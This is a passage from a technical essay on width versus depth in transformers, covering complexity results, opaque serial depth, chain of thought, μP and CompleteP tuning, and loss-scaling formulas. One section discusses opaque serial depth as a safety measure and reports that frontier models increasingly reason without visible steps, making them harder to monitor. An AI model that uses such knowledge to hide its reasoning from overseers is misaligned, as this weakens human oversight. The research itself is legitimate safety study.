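This appears to contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's result that no polynomial width is enough. The results differ because Merrill and Sabharwal use an ordinary feed-forward part with a single hidden layer, whereas Yehudai and colleagues assume that it can compute any function of its input. Following a ring around takes many steps or many rounds of doubling, and in their construction those steps happen inside the feed-forward part, where they don't count as layers. A real transformer would have to make that part deep. (Sanford and colleagues make the same assumption, but it matters less there because their vectors are too small to hold the problem.) Yehudai and colleagues' theorem is therefore about how much information has to move between tokens, and it gives little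 reason to expect a shallow transformer to solve connectivity on large graphs.

The paper has firmer results in favour of width on tasks that are naturally parallel. One such task is checking whether a directed graph contains two points that each have an arrow to the other. A network can do this with a fixed number of layers and a width proportional to n, the number of points. If the width is smaller, the depth must grow so that width times depth stays at least proportional to n, ignoring the number of heads and the precision. A million points and a width of 1,000 would require on the order of 1,000 layers. Doubling does not help, because the difficulty is the amount of information, not the length of a chain. This lower bound needs no conjecture, but it assumes the graph is given as lists of connections. Checking a proposed tour that uses every connection once is harder. Under the one-versus-two-cycle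 conjecture, it requires either a width that grows almost as fast as n² or a depth that grows with log n.

In their main experiment, Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers of about 100,000 parameters in five shapes:

| Layers | Width | Aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 89 | 45 |
| 4 | 63 | 16 |
| 8 | 45 | 6 |
| 10 | 40 | 4 |

The networks had to decide whether graphs of 50 or 100 points were connected, or count the triangles or rings of four points in them. All five shapes reached similar accuracy or error, and their training loss fell at similar rates. The shallow networks trained and ran much faster. Yehudai and colleagues suggest this is because graphics processors can work on a whole layer in parallel but have to run the layers one after another.

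These results show that extra depth can waste time, at least on such tasks. Counting triangles and small rings needs only a few dependent steps, whatever the graph's size. Checking whether a graph is connected might need more, but the researchers made many of their disconnected graphs by lowering the chance of a connection between nodes, so a network could often guess the answer from how sparse the graph was. They mixed several types of graph to weaken this clue. Long, winding paths would test the single-layer network harder, and the theory predicts that it should fail on them.

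### Problems without a known shortcut

Pointers and shuffles allow doubling because a network can combine the later steps before it knows the result of the earlier ones. For many processes nobody knows how to do this. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues) gives the example of balls bouncing in a box. A formula gives the position of a single ball after any length of time. With five balls, each collision depends on where the earlier collisions sent the balls, and the only known general method is to simulate the collisions in order.

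They hypothesize that reasoning, decision-making and predicting changing systems need more serial computation, and that parallel computation cannot make up for a lack of it. The theory behind this concerns problems that networks seem unable to solve even when their depth grows slowly with the size of the problem. One example is computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. If a transformer of logarithmic depth could do that, every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time would have a fast parallel solution, which most researchers think is false.

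Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is believed but not proven. But elsewhere on their companion page, they list the general forms of several problems, including many-body mechanics and some cellular automata, as proven to lie outside TC⁰. These problems are among the hardest in the polynomial-time class, but proving that they lie outside TC⁰ still requires the conjecture.

They also argue that, throughout the history of machine learning, more serial computation has overcome one obstacle after another. In one reinforcement learning study they cite, a network twice as deep controlled a simulated humanoid better than one 16 times as wide. That result is striking, but their history is selective. They write that the breakthroughs after the first deep image classifiers, including language models, used deeper networks rather than wider ones, yet the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased width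 much more than depth.

Even if the hypothesis is right, networks don't necessarily need more layers, because serial computation can also come from running the same layers repeatedly, searching through possible moves in a game, or writing out intermediate steps. However, a procedure with many steps doesn't always provide more serial computation. Liu and colleagues argue that diffusion image generators, which refine a picture over hundreds of steps, do not escape TC⁰ if each step uses a fixed-depth network, because a limited number of steps already gets arbitrarily close to the final result. Their proof assumes that the complexity of the data doesn't grow with the problem. Sometimes the serial computation can be avoided by asking a different question. For example, predicting the pressure of a gas does not require following each molecule.

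### Measuring the steps between written tokens

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of how much serial work a model can do without writing anything down. It is the length of the longest chain of basic operations between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens. The researchers are interested in the measure because of safety. If a task needs more steps than fit into one pass, the model has to put some of its reasoning into text, where people can check it.

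A basic operation takes at most two inputs. Adding up a row of numbers therefore takes several rounds, first adding pairs, then pairs of pairs, so a sum of n numbers has a depth of ⌈log₂ n⌉. For a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output, the calculation is:

- 2 steps for the first hidden layer (a multiplication and the nonlinear function)
- 4 steps for the second (a multiplication, two rounds of addition and the nonlinear function)
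- 3 steps for the output (a multiplication and two rounds of addition)

The total is 9. Strictly, depth is defined by the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. That circuit is very hard to find, so published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. They calculated only 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, and concluded that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But they gave that model just 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, which could explain much of the difference.

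Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refined the measure at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They allow more work in each basic operation, which brings the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters down to roughly 1,900. Absolute values therefore mean little, and only comparisons under the same rules are useful. For a standard transformer they give the approximation

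depth ≈ ℓ × (4⌈log₂ m⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where S is the length of the text in tokens. Layers multiply the total, while width enters only through a logarithm. Doubling the width adds four steps per layer, or about 5% in a typical model. Applied to the three ways of making a 32-layer network a hundred times larger, with 8,192 tokens of text, the formula gives:

| Network | Layers × width | Opaque serial depth |
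|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 32 × 4,096 | about 2,500 |
| Depth stays fixed | 32 × 41,000 | about 3,000 |
| Width grows faster | 64 × 29,000 | about 5,800 |
| Width and depth grow in proportion | 149 × 19,000 | about 13,400 |

So a developer who scales a model only by widening it gets a far larger model with hardly any more room for serial reasoning that isn't written out. This limits what the model can work out in a single pass, but it also keeps long reasoning in the text, which may be an advantage depending on the developer's aim.

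In practice, the measure has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available reasoning model above 17,000 and little growth in recent years, apart from the recent Kimi-K3. For closed models, the only evidence is a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

The measure counts possible steps whether or not they are useful, so a network that spends many layers on small corrections can still have a high value. The measure also depends on a judgment about what people can read. For example, DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole passage and then revises it in up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that its opaque serial depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the intermediate drafts count as readable. If they don't, the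 depth is up to 48 times that of a single round.

### Whether written reasoning replaces depth

A chain of thought lets a shallow model take more steps, because each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. A 10-layer network that writes eight tokens has gone through 80 layers in sequence. If it has the same number of parameters as an 80-layer network, it has also done eight times the arithmetic of one pass through that network. With enough written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve problems outside TC⁰, again assuming the usual conjectures.

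The number of written steps has to be large, however. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model stays within TC⁰, whereas the same growth in layers is enough for shuffles and routes. Sanford and colleagues compare written steps with layers on the k-hop task. A one-layer transformer needs to write at least k tokens unless it is very wide, while a deeper one needs about log₂ k layers and no writing. For 1,000 hops, that would be at least 1,000 tokens or about 11 layers. Their proof for the one-layer model works only for texts of far more than k⁶ tokens (k⁶ is a million for ten hops), and nobody has extended it to models with several layers. Still, it makes sense that writing takes more steps here, because a layer updates all the pointers at once while a chain of thought records one intermediate result at a time.

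A token also carries little information. A choice among 50,257 tokens carries at most about 16 bits, whereas the vector at the top of the network may have thousands of entries. Lunt made this a central part of his 2025 argument that language models are too wide and too shallow for deep thinking. He compared a model to a person who may think for ten seconds, must then write down one word, and forgets everything else before starting again. He also pointed out that GPT-3 can carry out at most 96 steps per token. His example was the Collatz process, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number x with 3x + 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1, so a model that had not memorised the answer could not count them in one pass. He expected language models to level off, and predicted that at the end of 2027 AI would still produce no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident.

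Some readers objected that the comparison with forgetting is wrong, because a transformer keeps the vectors it computed for earlier tokens and each layer can read what the layer below produced for all of them. Lunt replied that a layer still cannot use its own earlier conclusions, so it may have to repeat work, and that the numbers inside the feed-forward part are not available later. Both sides have a point, since very little is forgotten but stored information can only move upward through the layers. The model has to write a conclusion down to get it from the top of the network back to the bottom. Other readers thought written reasoning would be enough if developers trained models to use it well, and one argued that the networks were not wide enough.

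A model with 96 layers is also not always limited to 96 steps. In the k-hop task, it can follow a far longer chain when it can repeatedly double the number of steps it covers. Lunt's argument is stronger for the Collatz process, because nobody knows a general shortcut for it. But a model that can write down each number can easily count 111 steps.

Events have since gone against his forecast. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with the help of AI. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes how a model at Anthropic found a counterexample in December that settled another famous question, about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Today's leading models write out long reasoning before they answer. The depth of a forward pass seems to have changed little since GPT-4, so most of the additional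 serial computation probably came from this writing. That is good evidence that a network with on the order of a hundred layers can do deep intellectual work if it is allowed to write. How few layers would be enough is still unknown, and nobody has reported results like these from a network with ten.

Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. Better training may fit more useful steps into the same layers, for instance by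 finding shortcuts like doubling. Models may also know more and so need fewer steps. Changes in architecture could contribute too, and Sheffield and colleagues consider it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. If the first two explanations account for most of the improvement, earlier models were not using their full depth, and their number of layers was not yet the main limit on what they could do in one pass.

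## How very wide and very deep networks train

Most of the results so far describe what a network of a given shape could compute. What it learns also depends on the size of its random starting weights and on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The best values for both change with width and depth, so researchers who keep them fixed can blame a network's shape for poor results caused by bad tuning.

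### Two ways to make a network infinitely wide

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and a single input x:

f(x) = s × [v₁σ(u₁x) + v₂σ(u₂x) + … + v_mσ(u_mx)].

The weights u and v start as independent random numbers of typical size 1. The neurons' outputs, σ(u₁x) and so on, are the network's features, and s is a fixed factor that stops the total from growing with the width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, compared two choices that amount to s = 1/√m and s = 1/m. A single training step shows the difference, ignoring constants:

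1. With a learning rate of η, each weight u moves by about η × s, because it affects the output only through the factor s.
2. Each of these moves changes the output by about η × s².
3. All m changes push the output in the same direction, so together they change it by η × s² × m.
4. This total should stay near 1 at any width. If it grows, training becomes unstable, and if it shrinks, the network stops learning. The learning rate must therefore be about 1/(s² × m).
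5. Each feature then moves by about η × s, which equals 1/(s × m).

| | s = 1/√m | s = 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output before training | 1 | 1/√m |
| Learning rate | 1 | m |
| Change in each feature | 1/√m | 1 |
| The same with 10,000 neurons | 0.01 | 1 |
| The same with a million neurons | 0.001 | 1 |

With 1/√m scaling, the network still learns because many tiny changes add up in its output, but no single feature changes noticeably. As the width grows, the network turns into a kernel method, in which training on one example changes the prediction for any other input in proportion to a fixed measure of their similarity, called a kernel. For these networks, it is the neural tangent kernel, which is set before training starts.

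With 1/m scaling, the features keep changing at any width. The infinite-width limit under this scaling is called the mean-field limit, and theorists study it by tracking the distribution of weights across the layer's neurons instead of following each neuron. Four groups derived this limit around 2018, according to the blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, but for a few years the analysis covered only networks with one hidden layer. Yang and Hu extended it to deeper networks and proved that if training is stable and changes the output at all, an infinitely wide network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both.

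Language models depend on features learned in pretraining, so frozen features are a serious handicap. Yang and Hu show that in the kernel limit, pretraining a network and then adapting it to a new task works no better than starting from random weights. They tested this on Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors from text. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random. In the feature-learning limit, the city vectors separated from the state vectors, and the infinitely wide network did better on word analogies than networks of finite width.

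Wide networks in ordinary use do not seem to freeze in this way. In theory they should, if the learning rate is low enough to keep the outputs bounded, but Haas (2025), in *How Width Scaling Affects Neural Networks*, points out that the best learning rates in practice fall much more slowly with width than this theory requires. He attributes the difference to the loss function. With the −ln p loss of language models, training can stay stable even while the raw output scores grow without limit, so the hidden layers can keep learning. The kernel limit is therefore a poor argument against wide networks as people train them.

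### What an infinitely wide network can learn

An infinitely wide network has unlimited neurons, so it might seem able to learn things that no practical network could. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that in the mean-field scaling it cannot, at least if the amount of data is reasonable. Their targets are functions of d inputs that are each +1 or −1, and "polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of d. For a fixed number of layers, these three statements are equivalent:

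- An infinitely wide network learns the target from a polynomial number of examples.
- A network of polynomial width learns it from a polynomial number of examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes it with a small error.

The proof measures how hard a target is by the chance that a network with random weights computes it accurately. This chance shrinks exponentially with the width, at a rate per neuron that does not depend on the width. Vaintrob and Hänni call this rate the reduced entropy. If a small network computes the target, they replace each of its neurons with a large group of near-copies. The resulting wide network computes nearly the same function, and its reduced entropy stays polynomial. To get from the infinitely wide network to a small one, they pick a polynomial number of its neurons, keep the few directions in which the data has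 shaped them, and fill in the rest with fresh random noise. The small network then closely matches the infinite one on every input.

Kernel methods need more than a polynomial number of examples to learn some parity functions, even though small networks can compute them. A parity function indicates whether a chosen set of inputs contains an odd number of −1s.

The theorem compares networks of different widths at the same depth, so the depth separations still apply. If a target of this kind needs exponential width at a given depth, even an infinitely wide network of that depth cannot learn it from a polynomial number of examples.

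Its assumptions also differ considerably from practice. All 2^d inputs are equally likely, and the activation function is bounded, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. The learner is Bayesian, meaning that it draws a network at random, with much higher probability for networks that fit the data. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training would find the same solutions. The exponents in their bounds also grow with the number of layers. If each layer added just one to the exponent, a network with 100 inputs and 10 layers would have a bound of 10²⁰, so for deep networks the result is only of theoretical interest.

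### Carrying settings from narrow to wide networks

Yang and Hu used their analysis to develop a practical method, the maximal-update parameterization (μP), which makes every layer learn as fast as stability allows. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) adapts μP to Adam, a common training algorithm that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of its gradient's size.

A neuron in a hidden layer adds up m products. At the start of training, the weights are random and the products partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √m, and a weight variance of 1/m keeps the sum steady. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of these changes add up without cancelling and grow as m. The learning rate for these weights therefore has to fall as 1/m. Neurons that receive the input directly have a fixed number of incoming weights, so their learning rate can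 stay the same as m grows.

| Weights | Starting variance | Learning rate with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Input | does not depend on width | does not depend on width |
| Hidden | proportional to 1/m | proportional to 1/m |
| Output | proportional to 1/m² | proportional to 1/m |

The low variance of the output weights has the same effect as the factor 1/m in the two-layer example. In a transformer, μP also changes how attention scores scale with the size of the vectors being compared. The standard setup instead uses a single learning rate for all weights and a variance of 1/m for the output. In a very wide network, a learning rate low enough to keep the output scores from growing too large leaves the word vectors almost untrained. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that μP is the only stable rule of its kind under which every layer keeps learning features properly at large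 width.

Under μP, each layer behaves much the same at any width, so the best settings hardly change. In a small image classifier, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192 with the standard setup, but stayed the same under μP. Developers can therefore tune a narrow network and copy the settings to a wide one. The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a 40-million-parameter network of width 256 to choose settings for a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a model trained with the original GPT-3 settings. It also did about as well across a set of tests as the published GPT-3 model with twice as many parameters. The comparison was not entirely clean, since the two runs differed in numerical precision and,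 by mistake, in their type of attention.

μP also makes the benefit of width more reliable. With the standard setup, a wider network can end up worse than a narrower one at the same learning rate. To test μP at the extreme, the researchers trained transformers with only 4 layers and widths from 256 to 32,768, all with the same settings. The wider networks matched or beat the narrower ones throughout training, apart from a brief period around 100 million tokens, which may have been noise because they ran each network only once.

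All the networks in this experiment had 4 layers, but by the usual formula, the widest had about 52 billion parameters in its layers and the narrowest about 3 million. The experiment shows that width can keep helping at an aspect ratio as high as 8,192, but it didn't test whether a deeper network with 52 billion parameters would do better.

### Why deep networks are harder to train

In a plain stack of layers, each layer multiplies the size of the signal by some factor, and these factors compound. A ReLU sets about half of its inputs to zero, which halves the signal's average squared size. Without a correction, 30 layers would shrink it about a billionfold. Doubling the variance of the starting weights roughly cancels this effect, as Haas explains. The gradients that training sends back from the output pass through the same layers, so they can vanish or explode too. (Fahim and Karim blame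 decaying gradients for the poor results of their deepest networks.)

Residual connections give the signal and the gradients a direct path past each layer, but the layers' corrections can still compound. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple residual network with ReLUs, in which a typical choice of starting weights makes the squared size of the residual stream grow by half in every layer, or about 190,000-fold over 30 layers. Normalization prevents this by rescaling each layer's input to a standard size. Every layer then adds a correction of about the same size, and if the corrections are roughly independent, the stream's size after k layers grows only as √k.

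Even this slow growth reduces the effect of late layers. The tenth layer adds a correction about a third as large as the stream it joins, while the hundredth adds one only a tenth as large, which barely changes the stream's direction. Training can enlarge the later corrections, so this arithmetic doesn't prove that late layers do little in a trained model. Studies that remove layers from trained models test this more directly.

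μP was not designed to fix these problems. *Tensor Programs V* reports that most settings carried over reasonably well between transformers of different depths, but the best starting scale did not, and nothing in the theory guaranteed transfer across depth. The settings needed a separate rule for adding layers.

### CompleteP

The proposed rules multiply each layer's correction by a factor that shrinks with depth, so that a layer computes

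x + f(x)/ℓ^α.

*MuCon* (2026) argues that the smallest safe value of α is ½ if the corrections are independent, because the sum of their squared sizes, ℓ × ℓ^(−2α), grows without bound for any smaller α. An earlier rule, Depth-μP, uses this minimum and divides by √ℓ. Dey and colleagues argue for dividing by ℓ instead, and call the resulting set of rules CompleteP.

Their reason resembles the problem with the kernel limit. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. When training changes both weights, part of the change in output comes from each weight's change alone, and part comes from the product of the two changes. The product makes the layer's learning nonlinear. For Adam, stable training requires weight changes proportional to ℓ^(α−1), and the nonlinear part shrinks by the same factor relative to the rest. With α = ½ and 100 layers, it is a tenth as large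 as it would be in a single layer, so each layer learns almost as its linear approximation would. With α = 1, the nonlinear part doesn't shrink.

*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) traces researchers' different answers to the number of tables of weights between the stream and the correction. Dividing by √ℓ suits layers with one table, but transformer layers have several and need the stronger rule. In the paper's tests on GPT-2-style models, the best learning rate stayed the same at different depths under CompleteP but shifted under the older rule. According to *Loop-μP* (2026), networks that apply the same layer repeatedly also need to divide by the number of repetitions, because the repeated corrections point in similar directions and don't partly cancel.

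Dey and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that only CompleteP kept the best learning rate and starting scale steady. They then compared seven to ten shapes at each of three sizes: 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Each network saw 20 tokens of text per parameter. These were the losses at the largest size:

| Rule | 32 layers × 1,984 | 179 layers × 832 | Penalty for extra depth |
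|---|---|---|---|
| μP with no depth rule | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
| Divide by √ℓ | 2.326 | 2.417 | 0.091 |
| CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

Compared with μP alone, CompleteP saved 11.8% of the training compute for the 32-layer network and 34.4% for the 179-layer one. About half of the deep network's apparent disadvantage therefore came from poor settings. On tests of common sense, knowledge and reading, the 179-layer network trained with CompleteP averaged 54.3%, the same as the 32-layer network trained with μP.

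CompleteP also widened the range of acceptable shapes to include deeper, narrower networks. At 1.5 billion parameters, aspect ratios down to about 12 came within 1% of the best loss, compared with about 39 under μP. This raises the acceptable depth from roughly 44 layers to 96. However, the best shape was the same under both rules, and the deepest network still had a loss penalty of 0.044 nats.

The best shapes at the three sizes had 16 layers of width 512, 24 of width 1,024 and 32 of width 1,984. The best width nearly quadrupled while the best depth doubled, which supports the claim that width should grow faster than depth, but not that depth can stay fixed. But three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the aspect ratios, from 32 to 62, all fall within the range where Liu and Gore expect shape to make little difference.

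The compute savings also depend on the baseline. Dey and colleagues tuned the settings on a 2-layer network and used them at every other depth. Their figures therefore show how much CompleteP saves a developer who lacks the compute to tune deep networks directly. A developer who tuned the 179-layer network itself would likely gain less from CompleteP.

Settings chosen on a smaller model often work poorly on a deeper one, but this also depends on the training method. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that dividing by ℓ helped with every method it tested. Without a depth rule, the best learning rate changed less with depth than with width, but settings from a smaller model consistently gave a higher loss. By contrast, *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) reports that with its own training method, the best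 learning rate stayed about the same whatever the residual scaling or starting weights.

### Fair comparisons between shapes

Dey and colleagues argue that such problems biased earlier studies against depth. Kaplan and colleagues used the standard setup, which does not keep training consistent as networks become wider or deeper. *Gemstones* reduced the learning rate for deeper networks, but Dey and colleagues consider the adjustment incomplete and think this skewed its results towards shallower models.

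A study that copies its settings from a narrow, deep model may instead underestimate width, because with the standard setup, a learning rate chosen on a narrow network can be far too high for a wide one. A study that uses μP without a depth rule gives wide networks suitable settings but leaves deep ones badly tuned. Researchers can avoid both errors by tuning the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights separately for each shape, or by using rules that cover both width and depth and checking them on a few large networks.

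In the CompleteP experiments, correcting the settings narrowed the gap between a deep network and a better-shaped one by 0.04 nats. This is about a third of the 0.12 nats by which Fahim and Karim's wide network beat their deep one. Their networks were larger and had different shapes, so the correction might have a bigger or smaller effect on them. Still, it is hard to attribute a 0.12-nat difference to shape alone unless both networks were well tuned.

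## Formulas that split the error into a width part and a depth part

Even a well-tuned comparison only ranks the shapes that someone has trained. To estimate the best shape at other sizes, researchers fit formulas that give width and depth separate terms. Liu and Gore propose this one:

L = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_D/D^(1/3) + L₀

Here L is the loss, m the width, ℓ the number of layers, D the number of training tokens, and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. The first two terms add up to the model-size error, which a larger network could reduce. Liu and Gore argue that the powers of m, ℓ and D come from general mechanisms and stay the same across current language models. The coefficients c_m, c_ℓ and c_D depend on the data and the architecture, so they have to be fitted to trained models. The fit to the Chinchilla models gives c_m = 381, c_ℓ = 2.98, c_D = 1,084 and L₀ = 1.785 nats. With these values,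 the width and depth terms each add about 0.093 nats to the loss of a network with 32 layers of width 4,096.

### More features than dimensions

The width term is based on the idea that a language model represents far more features (properties such as a word's topic or language) than its vectors have entries. A vector with three entries has room for three perpendicular directions, so it can hold three features without overlap. To hold more, a network gives features directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works because only a few features are active at a time, but each active feature adds a small false signal to the others.

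This interference shrinks as the width grows. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so with m entries they average 1/m. The overlap between two such vectors is the part of one that lies along the other, so for unrelated vectors the squared overlap also averages 1/m. Arranging the vectors carefully hardly helps when there are many more features than entries. With 50,257 features in 4,096 entries, random directions have a typical overlap of 0.0156, and the best conceivable arrangement only lowers this to 0.0150. The error grows with the squared overlap, so doubling the width halves the error.

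In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this with a small network trained to compress up to 10,240 features into a narrow vector of width m and then recover them. They controlled how many features it stored by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights. When the network stored only as many features as fit without overlap, its error came from the rarer features it left out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, this error falls as 1/m^(α−1). Word frequencies have an α close to 1, so a language model that worked this way would gain little from extra width. When the network stored all the features with overlaps, the error fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, and faster only when α was above about 1.5.

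They also examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the models' output vectors for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m, and the size-dependent part of the loss fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04).

These results fit the theory but don't show that interference causes the loss, because random vectors also have squared overlaps of 1/m. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the measurements concern only the output table and don't identify what limits the loss in the rest of the network. It recommends testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature frequencies. The wider models in these families also usually had more layers, so the exponent of 0.91 describes the combined effect of width and depth. Liu, Liu and Gore expected a separate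 depth term but did not know its form.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) extends the theory and finds that more uneven feature frequencies lower the whole curve of loss against width. This agrees with Liu and Gore's view that the data mainly affect the coefficients.

### Layers that average out errors

A depth term followed in February 2026, when Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how trained models change a token's vector from layer to layer. They considered three ways in which a network might use its depth:

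- **Composition.** Each layer adds a new level of abstraction. Simple tokens should then need only the early layers and stop changing after them.
- **A smooth path.** The layers take small steps along a curve, so successive updates should point in similar directions.
- **Averaging.** Many layers make similar, imperfect attempts at the same correction, and their errors partly cancel. The updates should be about equally large, but successive ones should have little in common.

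Their main example was Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers, which they ran on about two million tokens of web text. They measured the angle between each token's vector before and after each layer. The first and last layers turned the vector by close to 90 degrees, while most of the middle layers each turned it by roughly 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6% of the tokens. The other 0.4% hardly changed in the middle layers, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents.

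In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers each turned the vector less on average, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The directions of successive updates were only weakly related, which is evidence against a smooth path. The patterns were broadly similar in the Qwen-2.5 and OPT families, although the last layer of the OPT models turned the vector less.

The two remaining explanations predict that the loss falls with depth at different rates. On a smooth path, a network takes ℓ steps of length 1/ℓ, and each step misses the curve by about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, they partly cancel and add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ², or 1/ℓ^1.5. The loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ³. With averaging, each layer contributes an error of about 1/ℓ, and these errors add up to √ℓ × 1/ℓ, or 1/√ℓ, so the loss falls only as 1/ℓ.

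The researchers tested both cases by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" network with 128 layers. The students had 6 to 48 layers and the same width as the teacher (32), so limited width caused no error. When all the teacher's layers were identical, its vectors followed a smooth path, and the students' loss approached the 1/ℓ³ rule after enough training. When each teacher layer had its own random weights, the path was not smooth, and the loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ. In this second case, the angles inside the students also resembled those in language models.

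However, the smooth-path students also followed a 1/ℓ rule early in training, and did so for longer when the teacher's predictions were sharply peaked, as many next-word predictions are. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues discount this case because the exponent would rise to 3 once training converged, but developers normally stop training language models while the loss is still falling. The weak relation between successive updates is therefore better evidence for averaging than the exponent is.

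The angles also measure only how far a layer moves the vector, and layers that move it equally far can do different jobs. The researchers acknowledge this and give an example. They scrambled a model's input for "The Space Needle" in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored one internal vector at a time to see which ones brought back the answer, "Seattle". They found that an earlier group of layers gathered information about the Space Needle and a later group extracted the city. Averaging might happen within each group, and extra layers might make the groups larger. The model could then still do the two-step lookups in the argument for depth, but most of the extra layers would only make each step more accurate.

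### The best shape for a given size

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues fitted the exponents to 203 training runs, reconstructed from the published Chinchilla results, after excluding the 40 runs with the highest loss. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 and the depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3. Leaving the unusual first and last layers out of the depth count gave 1.1 ± 0.2 for depth. Refitting on resampled data gave a depth exponent of 1.01 ± 0.02, but this is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 1.2, so the wider error range is safer to use. Liu and Gore later used 235 runs and found 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. Both pairs are broadly compatible with exponents of 1, which they then assume.

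The best shape follows from a small trade. Suppose a designer makes a network 1% wider without changing the number of parameters, N ≈ 12m²ℓ. The network must then have about 2% fewer layers. The width term falls by 1% and the depth term rises by 2%, and these changes cancel when the width term is twice as large as the depth term. That gives

c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, or m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ).

The best aspect ratio is therefore a constant, about 64 with the Chinchilla coefficients. These are the predictions for 8.05 billion parameters, the size of the two networks compared at the start:

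| Layers × width | Aspect ratio | Width term | Depth term | Model-size error | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 8,192 | 819 | 0.047 | 0.298 | 0.345 | 111% |
| 32 × 4,579 | 143 | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.176 | 8% |
| 55 × 3,493 | 64 | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.163 | 0% |
| 80 × 2,896 | 36 | 0.132 | 0.037 | 0.169 | 3% |
| 160 × 2,048 | 13 | 0.186 | 0.019 | 0.205 | 25% |

At the best shape, the model-size error falls as 1/N^(1/3), so a network's error corresponds to the parameter count of a well-shaped network with the same error. By this formula, the 10-layer network does only as well as a well-shaped network of about 860 million parameters, less than a ninth of its size. The 80-layer network does as well as a well-shaped one with about 7.3 billion.

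The exact optimum is uncertain. When Liu and Gore fitted the same formula to six Pythia models, they got c_m = 539, c_ℓ = 7.26 and a best aspect ratio of 37 ± 7. At 8 billion parameters, that ratio gives about 79 layers, so the 80-layer network has almost exactly the right shape according to this fit.

Liu and Gore's formula implies that aspect ratios from about 20 to 180 add as much as about 7% to the reducible loss, slightly more than their estimate of less than 5%. At either end of that range, the model-size error is nearly 14% above its minimum, and it makes up half of the reducible loss if the compute budget is split optimally between parameters and training tokens. Only ratios from roughly 24 to 157 keep the increase within 5%. Offsetting a 14% higher model-size error takes nearly 50% more parameters.

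With compute split this way, limited depth accounts for a sixth of the reducible loss, limited width for a third, and limited training for the remaining half. For a network with the best shape, eliminating the loss from limited depth would therefore help less than eliminating the loss from limited width.

### How fast depth should grow

If the aspect ratio stays constant, width and depth both grow as N^(1/3). A network 1,000 times larger than the 8-billion-parameter example should then be ten times as deep and ten times as wide, or about 550 layers of width 35,000.

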